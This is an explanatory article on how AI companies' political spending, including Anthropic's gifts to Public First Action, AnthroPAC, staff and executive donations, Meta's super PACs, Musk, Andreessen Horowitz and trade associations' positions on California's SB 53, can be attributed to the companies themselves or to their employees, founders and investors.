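Anthropic itself gave Public First Action $20 million of treasury money in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, and it announced both gifts. It is less clear whether the money had anything to do with elections. Anthropic says it couldn't have, because the terms of the gifts forbid it. But Public First Action has its own super PACs, and for two months after the first gift many reporters assumed that Anthropic was paying for campaign advertising.

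### The first gift and the missing condition

Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded Public First Action in November 2025. Of its three super PACs, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, and Public First is bipartisan. Citation Needed's *Public First* counted $23.3 million in spending by the three, including $13.2 million to support Alex Bores. It showed only $12.9 million in receipts, presumably because donor reports come later than spending reports. About two-thirds of that money appears to have come from Public First Action itself, which does not name its donors.

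In its February 12 announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while governments made AI policy. It complained that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations on the other side and said Public First Action was working to fill the gap. The best-known of those organisations was Leading the Future, so a reader could easily conclude that Anthropic was funding the same kind of fight. The announcement mentioned public education but not a ban on using the money in elections.

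The press mostly drew that conclusion. Bloomberg Government's headline was *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported that the company would spend the money "to back U.S. political candidates", and Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026) also got the recipient wrong, calling it a super PAC. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* more precisely described an advocacy group with ties to two super PACs. A week later, when Jobs and Democracy spent $450,000 on Bores's campaign, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) called it a committee "backed by Anthropic".

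The restriction became public in mid-April, when Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* quoted a company spokesperson as saying that Anthropic had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections". Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had disclosed it before, and Transformer admitted that it had made the same mistake as everyone else.

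Anthropic spoke up only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law on government contractors. That law bars contractors from contributing to federal candidates, parties and political committees. The Defense Department had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Before the first gift, the Washington Examiner had warned in *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* that a contractor could get around the ban by routing money to a super PAC through a 501(c)(4) group. Craig Holman of the watchdog group Public Citizen told the paper that earmarking the money for the super PAC would still be illegal, but that the FEC tends to overlook it. The Hamilton Company, a contractor, paid a fine of only $56,000 for giving $300,000 to a super PAC.

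The condition may therefore owe as much to legal caution as to any wish to stay out of campaigns. But Anthropic later described it as broader than the contractor law seems to require. In July the company wrote that neither gift could be used to influence an election for "federal, state, or local office", whereas its spokesperson had mentioned only federal elections in April. Reuters had named Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee, as one of the candidates the group supported, and the April wording would have allowed Anthropic's money into that race. Nobody has published the gift agreements, so outsiders can't check whether the wider ban was there from the start.

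When the second gift came, Axios reported the restriction along with the amount. By then, the earlier silence about it had probably helped Public First Action. Transformer argued that the group had looked like a credible counterweight to Leading the Future because people thought a fast-growing AI company was paying for its campaigns. If such super PACs exist mainly to impress legislators, as Molly White suggested, a legislator who wrongly believed that Anthropic would fund ads in her race might have behaved as if it were true. Anthropic could have corrected the misleading headlines in February with one sentence, though it didn't write them.

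### What $20 million can free

Even if Public First Action fully obeys the restriction, Anthropic's gift could increase the group's election spending, because money given for one purpose can free other money for another. If the group had already set aside $20 million from other donors for public education, it could spend Anthropic's $20 million on education instead and move the other donors' money to campaigns.

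There is a limit to how much a gift can free:

money freed ≤ the smaller of (the gift) and (the unrestricted money the group would otherwise have spent on education)

Suppose that a group has $60 million from other donors, who have set no conditions. It plans to spend $45 million on education and $15 million on elections. Then a company gives it $20 million for education only. The group might respond in either of two ways (all figures in millions of dollars):

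| | Education, paid for by the gift | Education, paid for by other donors | Elections, paid for by other donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan before the gift | 0 | 45 | 15 |
| The gift frees nothing | 20 | 45 | 15 |
| The gift frees all $20 million | 20 | 25 | 35 |

If the gift doesn't free any of the group's other money for elections, the group spends more on education and the same amount on elections. If the group instead shifts an amount equal to the whole gift from education to elections, its education spending doesn't rise and its election spending more than doubles. The company's dollars pay for education in both cases, so the company can truthfully say that none of its money went to elections.

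A smaller group would have less money to free up for campaigning. If it had $9 million and planned to spend $5 million of it on education, a $20 million gift could free up only that $5 million.

A gift that bans election use could still let a 501(c)(4) group spend more on elections if the group is already at its legal limit. People usually assume that tax law requires election work to stay below half of such a group's spending. On that assumption, a group with $60 million could spend just under $30 million on elections. A further $20 million for education would raise its budget to $80 million and the limit to just under $40 million, allowing almost $10 million more in election spending. Transformer cautions that the true limit may be well below half, which would make the increase smaller too.

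To tell the cases apart, an auditor would have to check whether the group spent less of other donors' money on education after the gift arrived. That would take the budget the group drew up before it expected the gift, and a ledger that separates restricted from unrestricted money. A record of what Anthropic's own dollars bought wouldn't be enough, and neither would the group's tax return, which will list its grants to super PACs but not the plans it dropped. The first gift is especially hard to judge because Public First Action was only three months old and had no earlier year for comparison. The second would be easier, since the group's accounts should show what it was spending on education before July.

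Citation Needed lists $5.5 million in apparent transfers from Public First Action to its super PACs between February 17 and 24, within twelve days of Anthropic's announcement. Such transfers would be expected if the gift had freed other donors' money, but also from any group backing candidates in the March primaries.

According to figures in Axios, Anthropic gave a quarter of the $80 million that Public First Action had raised by the end of June. Other donors gave the remaining $60 million, more than enough to cover the group's $20 million of spending unless they restricted their gifts too. Transformer asked in April how much of the group's money could go to elections, but its spokesperson did not answer.

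There is little sign that the second gift led to a surge in campaigning. Sledge found that the two rival networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries and that AI super PACs then cut back sharply on congressional races. Public First Action could have saved any money the gift freed up for later, but it doesn't seem to have spent much of it on the 2026 general election.

Money for education can also help a candidate directly, without being shifted to another use. Public First Action ran ads saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking viewers to call and urge him to support AI safeguards. Transformer explains that such an ad doesn't necessarily count as political activity for tax purposes, because it doesn't directly tell anyone how to vote. If Anthropic's agreements use a similar definition, the company's money could pay for ads praising a sitting congressman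 in an election year.

### AnthroPAC: the staff's money and the company's choices

On April 3, 2026, Anthropic registered a company PAC called AnthroPAC. Employees can each give it up to $5,000 a year. OpenAI says it has no company PAC.

By October 14, Anthropic's PAC had raised $403,937 and spent $321,669, according to Transformer's *AnthroPAC* (2026). The co-founder Jack Clark and the researcher Jan Leike were among those who gave the annual limit of $5,000. More than 20 others, including another co-founder, Jared Kaplan, had each given $2,080 in five instalments of $416. Each instalment was about a twelfth of the annual limit, so they had probably signed up for monthly payments.

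The people who fund AnthroPAC do not choose its recipients. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties* reported that a bipartisan board would oversee the committee and that Anthropic's treasurer had signed its registration. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) described it as a way for the company to make campaign contributions. That description is fair because the company set up the committee, gave it the company's name and is legally allowed to control it. An engineer who contributes $5,000 lets the committee decide who receives the money. If AnthroPAC supports a senator whom the engineer dislikes, it makes much more sense to treat the gift as Anthropic's political position than as the engineer's.

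Staff contribute voluntarily and could stop if they disliked the choices. That gives them some influence, but they don't make the choices themselves.

AnthroPAC's donations also look like a company's, following the investor's pattern that Bonica found in most company PACs. It gave $94,250 to 38 Democrats and $104,000 to 43 Republicans, plus $15,000 to each of the four party committees that run House and Senate campaigns. Its recipients include Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader; Tom Emmer, the House Republican whip; and Jay Obernolte, the co-author of the preemption draft.

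AnthroPAC gave nothing to Bores or to two other congressional candidates popular with AI safety supporters, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel. Wiener, a California legislator, led the effort to pass his state's AI transparency law, SB 53. Anthropic employees gave those three candidates about $657,000 directly, according to Transformer, more than three times what AnthroPAC gave to all 81 of its candidates. Timing may explain why AnthroPAC left out Bores, since it had still not picked any candidates in late May and he lost in June. But the employees' choices clearly differed from the company's, and treating them as the same would misrepresent both.

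### Large gifts from Anthropic's staff

The biggest personal donation was the $1 million that Dario Amodei gave to the Public First super PAC on May 4, which became public in July. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) noted that the committee may spend the money for or against candidates. The committee is the election arm of the same group that may not use Anthropic's money in elections.

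Four members of Anthropic's technical staff followed within a few days of one another in June:

| Donor | Date | Gift to the Public First super PAC |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Lofgren | June 8 | $999,900 |
| Jan Leike | June 8 | $400,000 |
| Nicholas Joseph | June 10 | $250,000 |
| Shauna Kravec | June 11 | $500,000 |

Leike also gave $100,000 to each of the group's two partisan super PACs. Another employee, Daniel Ziegler, gave $790,000 to Dream NYC, a separate super PAC that supported Bores.

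People who work at Anthropic gave the Public First super PAC $3.15 million of the $4.9 million it had raised, so Citation Needed is imprecise when it describes the PAC as "funded chiefly by the AI company Anthropic". A federal contractor's employees are free to give, but the company would probably have broken the law if it had given that money itself while it held a federal contract.

Many more employees gave smaller sums to campaigns. By the end of March 2026, federal records listed 302 donations from Anthropic staff worth more than $880,000, according to Transformer. Donors gave just over $12,500 each on average, which implies about 70 donors. The median gift was $3,500, the most a person may give a candidate for one election. Transformer suggests that staff give so much because their pay is very high and many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to give where their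 money will do the most good. It also points to discussions on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people worried about AI, where users had urged others to support several of the same candidates.

Anthropic replied that its employees "make their own political donations as private citizens". It added that they care deeply about how governments handle AI and that how they take part is up to them. OpenAI makes essentially the same argument about Brockman.

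### OpenAI employees against their president's super PAC

Some OpenAI employees have given money to the side opposing Brockman's. Citing a Wired investigation, Fearn (2026) reports in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that seven current employees gave more than $215,000 to the Guardrails Alliance. The alliance, a super PAC, launched in June to counter Leading the Future, with money from technology workers, labour unions and parents, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026).

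Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave the alliance $200,000 of the $215,000, and three other researchers, Gabriel Wu, Julie Steele and Jason Wolfe, gave $5,000 each. Cerón Uribe also gave $200,000 to Dream NYC and $28,000 to Bores, Wiener and Rutinel. He told Wired that his four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable. People who listed OpenAI as their employer also gave about $220,000 directly to Bores, Wiener and Rutinel.

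The sums are far smaller than the Brockmans'. Guardrails had raised about $742,000 by the end of June, roughly a hundredth of Leading the Future's total. Sneha Revanur, who runs the AI policy group Encode, said the gifts suggested that OpenAI's employees felt free to oppose their leaders. The gifts also make it very hard to argue that staff donations reveal a company's position, since that would put OpenAI on both sides of the same New York primary.

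### Culture or company position?

The number of employee donations, 302, is a good measure of Anthropic's culture, but it doesn't establish the company's position. If 70 people each decide for themselves to support Bores, the company hasn't decided anything, and adding another 70 wouldn't change that. Showing the company's position would require evidence that it was involved in the donations, for example by asking staff to give, arranging meetings with the super PAC or rewarding those who donated. No one has reported anything of the kind at Anthropic.

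The pattern also has a good alternative explanation. Staff at Coefficient Giving, Redwood Research, 80,000 Hours and the Alignment Research Center gave to Bores and Wiener, as did OpenAI's safety researchers. Those four organisations are all part of the same San Francisco Bay Area community of effective altruists and AI safety researchers. Since people with different employers made the same choices, their ties to this community are a more likely explanation than an instruction from Anthropic, which may simply have hired more of the community's members.

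This explanation works less well for the largest gifts. Four people gave more than $2.1 million to one super PAC in four days, about two weeks before the New York primary, which suggests that somebody asked them to. It could have been the super PAC's fundraisers or a colleague acting privately. If it was someone at Anthropic whose job is politics, the gifts would be much closer to an act of the company. The federal records don't show who asked.

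Amodei's gift is the hardest to separate from the company, because he runs it and gave to a network that it was already funding. His money could be used for the one thing that the company's could not. Richter and Werner found the same when executives gave to candidates who refused PAC money. There is also some evidence of planning. In November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's summary of a New York Times report, senior employees at Anthropic were discussing how the company could spend money on politics, and its executives were likely to donate to Carson's new network. If that is right, people at the company were discussing its spending and its executives' gifts at the same time, months before either happened.

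None of this proves that Amodei gave on Anthropic's behalf. But his giving is more closely tied to his company than Brockman's is in one respect, because Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million, while OpenAI denies giving anything to Leading the Future or its affiliates. Bruce Freed told Inc. that boards should weigh the risk to a company's reputation when an executive's political giving overlaps with its business. That advice applies to both Anthropic's board and OpenAI's.

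### Does the regulation serve Anthropic's business?

Citation Needed reports that critics suspect Anthropic of pushing policies that would benefit its business. Anthropic denied this in February, saying that effective governance "means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It also denied trying to hold back smaller developers, since it wants transparency rules to apply only to the companies with the most powerful models. In an earlier Anthropic statement, Amodei presented the company's policy work as part of its mission as a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose alongside profit.

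The criticism is stronger for some policies than for others. A rule that exempts small companies largely avoids the common complaint that only big companies can afford to comply with regulation. Anthropic also says that governments should ultimately be able to slow or block the release of dangerous models, which could cost it a great deal of money. On the other hand, it wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and action against distillation attacks, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Those measures would hold back Anthropic's foreign competitors, whatever their effect on national security.

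The $40 million in company gifts is Anthropic's own act, whether it wanted safer AI, weaker competitors or both. Motive matters more for employees' donations, because anyone who owns shares in Anthropic could gain from policies that help it. But an engineer who gives Bores $3,500 can hardly expect one more ally in Congress to raise the value of the engineer's shares by that much, so conviction seems the more likely reason. That argument is weaker for gifts of $1 million from people who may own far more stock.

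## Company, owner and investor money: Meta, Musk and Andreessen Horowitz

According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-linked super PACs and nonprofits ahead of the midterms. The Center calls these donors "Big AI" and names OpenAI among them, although OpenAI says it has given nothing to super PACs. Grouping the donors helps measure the industry's influence in Congress, but it is less useful for working out what one company wants, because a company is much more closely tied to a campaign it pays for than to one its owner or investor pays for.

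### Meta's super PACs

Meta, which develops its own AI models, is the easiest case. In September 2025 it announced a super PAC called the American Technology Excellence Project to support state candidates from both parties, according to Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025). A Meta spokesperson said the company was putting "tens of millions" of dollars into it. Brian Rice, Meta's vice president of public policy, explained the decision in a statement quoted by Quartz, saying that a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" threatened American investment in AI.

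Meta started the committee, funded it and explained its purpose in the company's own name. Outsiders have to argue about whether OpenAI did each of these things for Leading the Future.

The committee's name doesn't mention Meta, and neither do the names of two others in the network, Forge the Future, which supports Republicans, and Making Our Tomorrow, which supports Democrats. A voter who saw one of their ads would have to look up who was behind it. That is a good reason to criticize the names, but the campaign is still attributable to Meta, which has paid for it. MediaPost's *Meta Launches National Super PAC To Fight AI Regulation*, however, gives the name of the company's California committee as Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, whose first four initials spell META.

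Reports of Meta's total spending differ. Axios lists $45 million for the American Technology Excellence Project and another $65 million for the two partisan committees, which would make $110 million without the California committee. But *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) cites a New York Times report that puts Meta's total commitment, across four super PACs, at $65 million. That equals the $45 million plus the $20 million Meta gave its California committee, so Axios probably counted much of the money twice. The two partisan committees presumably drew on the same $65 million.

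Meta has also taken some of it back:

| Committee | Meta's gifts | Refunds in July and August 2026 | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Technology Excellence Project | $45 million | $22 million | $23 million |
| California committee | $20 million | $3 million | $17 million |
| Total | $65 million | $25 million | $40 million |

A company spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and would not say more. Meta may have lost interest in some races, or concluded that AI money was hurting the candidates it was meant to help. Either way, a super PAC that returns almost half its founder's money mid-campaign looks very much like an arm of that founder.

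Even when political spending is clearly a company's own, it supports only limited conclusions about the company's views. Meta's California committee spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, the Democratic candidate for governor. It's reasonable to infer that Meta thought Becerra would be better for its business than his rivals, but not that Meta shares his views on health care.

Someone who checked only the usual sources on Meta's political spending could miss nearly all of this money. According to contributions.fyi's *Meta Platforms, Inc*, Meta's company PAC gave $663,200 to 148 current members of Congress between 2021 and 2026, about 1 percent of what the company put into its super PACs. Molly White's tracker also seems to have missed much of the money, probably because Meta's committees work mostly in state races and do not all report to the FEC. In July, Citation Needed attributed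 18 percent of $199 million, or about $36 million, to all the companies outside the top three, which is less than Meta's $65 million.

Reporters sometimes credit Meta's money to its chief executive, which is the reverse of the usual mistake. Anastasakos's headline attributes the $65 million to Mark Zuckerberg, and her article says he donated $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Brennan Center's *Money in Politics Roundup* (2025) lists Meta as the donor of that $1 million. The mistake is understandable because Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and could probably have insisted on either gift. But Meta's other shareholders paid for part of both. They also can't outvote him, so the "corporate democracy" that the Supreme Court relied on in *Citizens United* gives them little protection.

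### Musk's personal giving

Elon Musk also dominates his companies, but he has donated his own money. He gave $486 million to candidates and committees in the 2026 cycle, more than any other donor, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026). Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok models, and his rocket company SpaceX now owns it. If a tracker credited his gifts to xAI, the company's spending would appear to be more than twice White's July total for all 18 companies she follows.

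Very little of Musk's money had a visible connection to AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *'I've done enough'*, breaks down an earlier New York Times count of $474 million in federal gifts up to October 14. Musk's own committee, America PAC, which works to turn out Republican voters, got about $216 million. The Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Senate Republicans, received $168 million, and its House counterpart received $30 million. These three groups account for 87 percent of the total. According to the Times, Musk put about $212 million behind one candidate, Ken Paxton, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Texas.

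The remaining $60 million of Musk's disclosed giving went to other Republican groups and candidates and to state efforts in Michigan, Texas and Wisconsin. Even if all of it had gone to AI campaigns, which is very unlikely, AI would have accounted for an eighth of the total. None of the recipients that Stanciuc names is an AI group. Musk also gave to groups that don't disclose their donors, so he may have paid for AI campaigning that nobody has traced to him.

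Of Musk's gifts, the one to MAGA Inc. most resembles the AI industry's other political spending. According to the Brennan Center, he gave $5 million on June 27, 2025, shortly after expressing regret about his public quarrel with the president. Days later he attacked Trump's budget bill again and promised to support a Republican congressman who had opposed it. A company trying to win favour with the White House would be unlikely to do that.

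Musk's control of his companies is a serious argument for treating his political gifts as corporate. At a company with hired managers, the chief executive's politics can differ from the company's, and the board can object if he confuses the two. Musk has the final say at xAI, so its position on a bill is likely to be his own. SpaceX is also a federal contractor, so it could not lawfully have given to America PAC itself. An executive who gives where his company can't may be giving in its place.

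But control shows only that Musk could have made his companies' politics match his own, not that he was giving on behalf of any of them. He also runs the carmaker Tesla, and nothing about a gift to help Paxton ties it to xAI more than to Tesla or SpaceX. His earlier spending also suggests that he wasn't acting for a particular company. He spent roughly $290 million on the 2024 election, before SpaceX owned xAI, and America PAC used much of it to knock on doors for Trump. Isenstadt (2026), in *Musk plans massive push for GOP in midterms*, reported that Musk revived the same committee in July 2026.

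Andrew Romeo, a spokesman for Musk's super PAC, also described the giving as partisan, saying the money would give Republicans "a fighting chance to defy history", according to MPR News' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026), an Associated Press story. Musk also had personal reasons to want Republican majorities, since a Democratic Congress might investigate him. Trump said he would protect Musk if that happened.

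Musk's donations are therefore best read as personal. That would change if SpaceX had reimbursed him, if xAI's lobbyists had helped choose the recipients, or if he had given to a group fighting over the rules for AI developers, but no one has reported any of these. Because Musk controls xAI, his public statements about AI regulation are good evidence of what the company will do, but a donation to the Senate Leadership Fund is not such a statement.

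### Andreessen Horowitz's gifts

Andreessen Horowitz is the largest source of Leading the Future's money. It owns stakes in many companies, including OpenAI, but doesn't control OpenAI.

FEC records do not make it entirely clear whether the firm or its founders gave that money. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported, from the filings for 2025, that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given $12.5 million. A July article on the Chinese financial site 金融界, *AI巨头豪掷数千万美元布局美国选举* (2026), listed $50 million from the firm and another $25 million from the two men, counting some of the money twice.

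The FEC's rule for LLCs taxed as partnerships would explain why the money appears under both names. Partners normally split such a contribution in proportion to their shares of the profits, but they may agree that only some of them will bear it. Leading the Future's records list only two partners, the founders, with equal amounts, which suggests such an agreement.

If that is right, the firm made the payments and its founders bore the cost. Either way, it is fair to call the $50 million Andreessen Horowitz's, because the money came through the firm's own LLC and the firm lobbies for the same policies. According to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026), the firm's chief lobbyist, Collin McCune, is regularly the first outsider senior White House officials call about moves that could affect tech companies' AI plans.

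Attributing the firm's spending to OpenAI is harder to justify. Sledge accurately wrote that "the president of OpenAI and its investors" had bankrolled Leading the Future, but a hurried reader could assume the whole $75 million represented OpenAI's position, when two-thirds of it came from a firm with its own interests.

**Why a stake says so little.** An investor cares about the value of everything it owns. Its gain from a policy is roughly

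gain = s₁ΔV₁ + s₂ΔV₂ + … + sₙΔVₙ

where s is the share it owns of each company and ΔV is the change that the policy makes to that company's value. A political gift tells outsiders, at most, whether the investor expects the whole sum to be positive. It doesn't reveal the sign of any single term.

Suppose that a firm owns 1 percent of an AI developer worth $900 billion and 15 percent of a group of startups with a combined value of $100 billion. (The numbers are invented.) A new safety rule would raise the developer's value by 2 percent, because smaller rivals would struggle to comply, and lower the startups' value by 5 percent. The firm would gain $180 million on the developer and lose $750 million on the startups. It would have good reason to campaign against the rule, even though the rule would add $18 billion to the value of its most valuable portfolio company.

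Something like this conflict appeared in 2026. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and OpenAI agree that Washington should set the rules, but differ about what the rules should contain. In its policy newsletter, a16z argues that the Constitution gives Congress, not the states, the power to preserve a single national market, and OpenAI has called for a national framework. Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, explained on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, that the firm wants governments to regulate harmful uses of AI and leave the development of models alone. The firm also fears that rules for developers will entrench big companies at the expense of startups, which it calls "little tech".

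OpenAI, one of those big companies, moved towards supporting rules for developers during the year. It backed mandatory outside audits and the stricter Illinois bill that another group supported by Andreessen Horowitz had opposed. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI also sided with Anthropic against open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. Andreessen Horowitz has long defended such models, and government restrictions on them would hurt startups that build on them. Anyone who had used the firm's gifts to predict OpenAI's positions in 2026 would have got several wrong.

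Andreessen and Horowitz were already political donors before AI became an election issue. The Brennan Center reports that they gave $70 million to cryptocurrency super PACs in the previous cycle. In White's July figures, their firm accounts for 47 percent of $199 million, or about $94 million, so more than $40 million of its giving in this cycle went to recipients other than Leading the Future.

An investor can sometimes act for a company it has invested in. OpenAI might have asked Andreessen Horowitz to give, or the two might have planned the super PAC together, and Chris Lehane's advice at the launch is a reason to look into this. But the evidence for either would be what OpenAI did, and the firm's shares in OpenAI would add almost nothing to it.

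### The Tools for Humanity gift

Sam Altman's two companies raise a similar problem. Tools for Humanity, which Altman co-founded, gave $5 million to MAGA Inc. a week before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The company scans people's irises to verify that they are human and is behind a cryptocurrency. It is separate from OpenAI. The Brennan Center found no other contribution by Tools for Humanity in federal campaign finance records.

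The gift is plainly the act of Tools for Humanity, which used its own money. Connecting it to OpenAI means linking the company to Altman and then Altman to OpenAI, as some writers readily do. A later Brennan Center article counted "OpenAI’s cofounder Sam Altman" among the AI interests that had given MAGA Inc. millions, apparently because of this gift. Altman also personally gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. The headline of Fortune's *Sam Altman says Trump will ‘lead our country into the age of AI’* (2024) credited that donation to OpenAI, while the story called it personal.

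Altman may well have approved the $5 million, and may have hoped it would help OpenAI too. But Tools for Humanity had its own reasons to want good relations with the new administration, which later favoured the crypto industry. Altman's much smaller personal gifts are better clues to OpenAI's interests. In 2025 he gave the legal maximum to Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee and has promised to keep working on preemption, and to Thom Tillis, the only senator who did not vote to remove the moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill. Both had power over AI policy, which is the pattern Teso found when executives gave to help their companies.

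A shared founder is weak evidence that a political gift reflects a company's position, even when the gift is large. Musk also co-founded OpenAI, so a rule that treated founders' other companies and causes as OpenAI's would have to count his $486 million too.

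## Trade associations and industry coalitions

In June 2026 OpenAI promised to argue for AI safety "directly, transparently, and in our own name". It also belongs to trade associations that do their own advocacy. TechNet, a national association of technology companies, has announced OpenAI as a member, and promises in *We are the Voice of American Innovation* that its staff "advocate with policymakers on behalf of our member companies". This seems inconsistent with OpenAI's statement that no outside political group speaks for it, unless OpenAI doesn't regard a trade association as a political group.

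Trade association dues come from a company's treasury, so paying them is the company's own act. It is harder to say whether the company shares a particular position the association takes. That depends on how the association reached the position and what the company itself has said.

### How an association reaches a position

Members of a typical association pay annual dues, which often rise with their revenue. The association's staff follow bills, draft letters about them, and send the drafts to a committee of the members' lobbyists for comment. A board of the larger members settles serious disputes, but most letters never reach it. A company that cares a great deal about a bill can therefore do much to shape the association's position, while one with a mild objection usually doesn't press it.

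A trade association tends to take positions that every member can accept, which makes it easier to oppose a bill than to endorse one. Forty companies may disagree about what an AI safety bill should require and still agree that its deadlines are too short.

Some associations give their funders more say than others. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, sits on TechNet's executive council, according to TechNet's *Kerry McLean*, a profile of another council member. By contrast, corporate partners of Chamber of Progress, a centre-left technology group, have neither a vote nor a veto, and the group does not speak for individual partners, according to National Law Review's *Chamber of Progress*. Its positions are therefore weaker evidence of what a funder thinks. But a partner can still stop paying, and it usually has a good idea of what it is funding. Axios' *Google alum launches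 new progressive tech coalition* (2021) reported that Google, Facebook and Amazon were early funders and that the group's founder, Adam Kovacevich, once led Google's policy team.

A trade association can take a position that benefits a member but that the member would not state itself. An AI developer that tells customers it welcomes safety rules would look bad if it wrote to a legislator opposing one. If an association writes the letter, the same argument gets made, and any criticism falls on the whole industry. Legislators may also take the letter more seriously because it seems to represent many employers rather than one company worried about its costs.

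Companies also join trade associations for reasons unrelated to a given bill. TechNet offers its members federal lobbying expertise, relationships in Washington and direct contact with policymakers. TechNet has announced that Anthropic is a member, and this help may well matter more to the company than a disagreement over one state law.

### Five companies and one California bill

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, shows how far an association and its members can differ. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. Shortly before the final votes, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed everyone who had registered a position:

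| Company | Its own registered position | Positions of associations it has joined or funded |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Support | TechNet: oppose unless amended |
| OpenAI | None | Business Software Alliance: oppose; TechNet: oppose unless amended |
| Microsoft | None | Business Software Alliance: oppose |
| Google | None | Chamber of Progress: oppose; TechNet and CCIA: oppose unless amended |
| Meta | None | Chamber of Progress: oppose; CCIA: oppose unless amended |

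CCIA is the Computer & Communications Industry Association, to which Google and Meta have long belonged. The table may overstate some links, since Google's and Meta's funding of Chamber of Progress dates from its launch in 2021, and OpenAI and Anthropic may not both have been in TechNet by September 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, all five companies also belong to the forum, but it works mainly on technical safety and isn't on the committee's lists.

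No AI developer registered against the bill under its own name; all the registered opposition came from associations and business groups. A year earlier, OpenAI, Google and Meta had openly opposed a stricter forerunner, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. NetChoice, another association that counts Google and Meta as members, published a joint letter asking for the veto, in which the signatories complained that SB 1047 "regulates model development instead of misuse" (NetChoice, 2024). By 2025 the companies had either softened their views or preferred to let others object.

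In an August 11, 2025 letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, OpenAI's head of global affairs asked California to treat developers as complying with its rules if they signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025). He didn't mention SB 53 or ask Newsom to stop it. Ten days later, the Business Software Alliance (2025) sent legislators a letter opposing SB 53, with a footnote that listed OpenAI and Microsoft among the alliance's 40 members. The alliance called the bill "extremely prescriptive" and asked for a single national law instead.

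Lehane's proposal and the Alliance's letter would each have left California with less power over OpenAI. But the letter was not a reliable guide to OpenAI's views on details. The Alliance called outside audits premature, but a year later OpenAI was backing bills in Congress that would require them. OpenAI may have changed its mind, or it may never have shared the objection.

TechNet contradicted its members more directly. Together with CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce, it complained that the bill covered only developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, although a small company can also build a dangerous model. Lehane had asked Newsom to exempt smaller developers, and Anthropic's letter of support praised the bill for doing so. TechNet's position on this point was therefore not the lowest common denominator of its AI developers. It may have reflected the interests of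 large members in other lines of business, or the lobbyists may have just used an argument they thought would work.

The committee's lists may also be out of date, as the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest changes to the bill. Legislators had just narrowed it to meet opponents' concerns, removing the audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Business Software Alliance wrote before those changes, but TechNet and its partners wrote afterward and still wanted more, including at least 60 days for companies to fix a violation before facing a penalty.

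The American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, opposed New York's RAISE Act and the stricter Illinois bill. None of the five developers is known to belong to it, and OpenAI has since named the RAISE Act and SB 53 as possible models for federal law, according to Transformer.

Companies can endorse a policy under their own names as well as through their associations. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* includes TechNet, NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, and it also lists Meta, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz individually. One of the measures they endorsed, the SANDBOX Act, would let AI companies apply for temporary exemptions from federal rules. Meta's own endorsement makes its position on that bill clear, but TechNet's support is only weak evidence of Google's position, since Google did not sign.

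### Research on lobbying together

Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi (2012) matched federal lobbying spending to American industries and measured how much of each industry's lobbying on trade policy went through an association. Industries with many competitors selling similar products tended to lobby together. In industries with a few large companies and distinctive products, companies did more of their lobbying individually.

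Their explanation is based on what a company can gain by lobbying alone. If a steel producer wins a tariff only on its own grade of steel, buyers may switch to a similar grade and the producer gains little. It does better to join its rivals in seeking protection for all of them. A company whose product has no close substitute can raise its price and keep the benefit.

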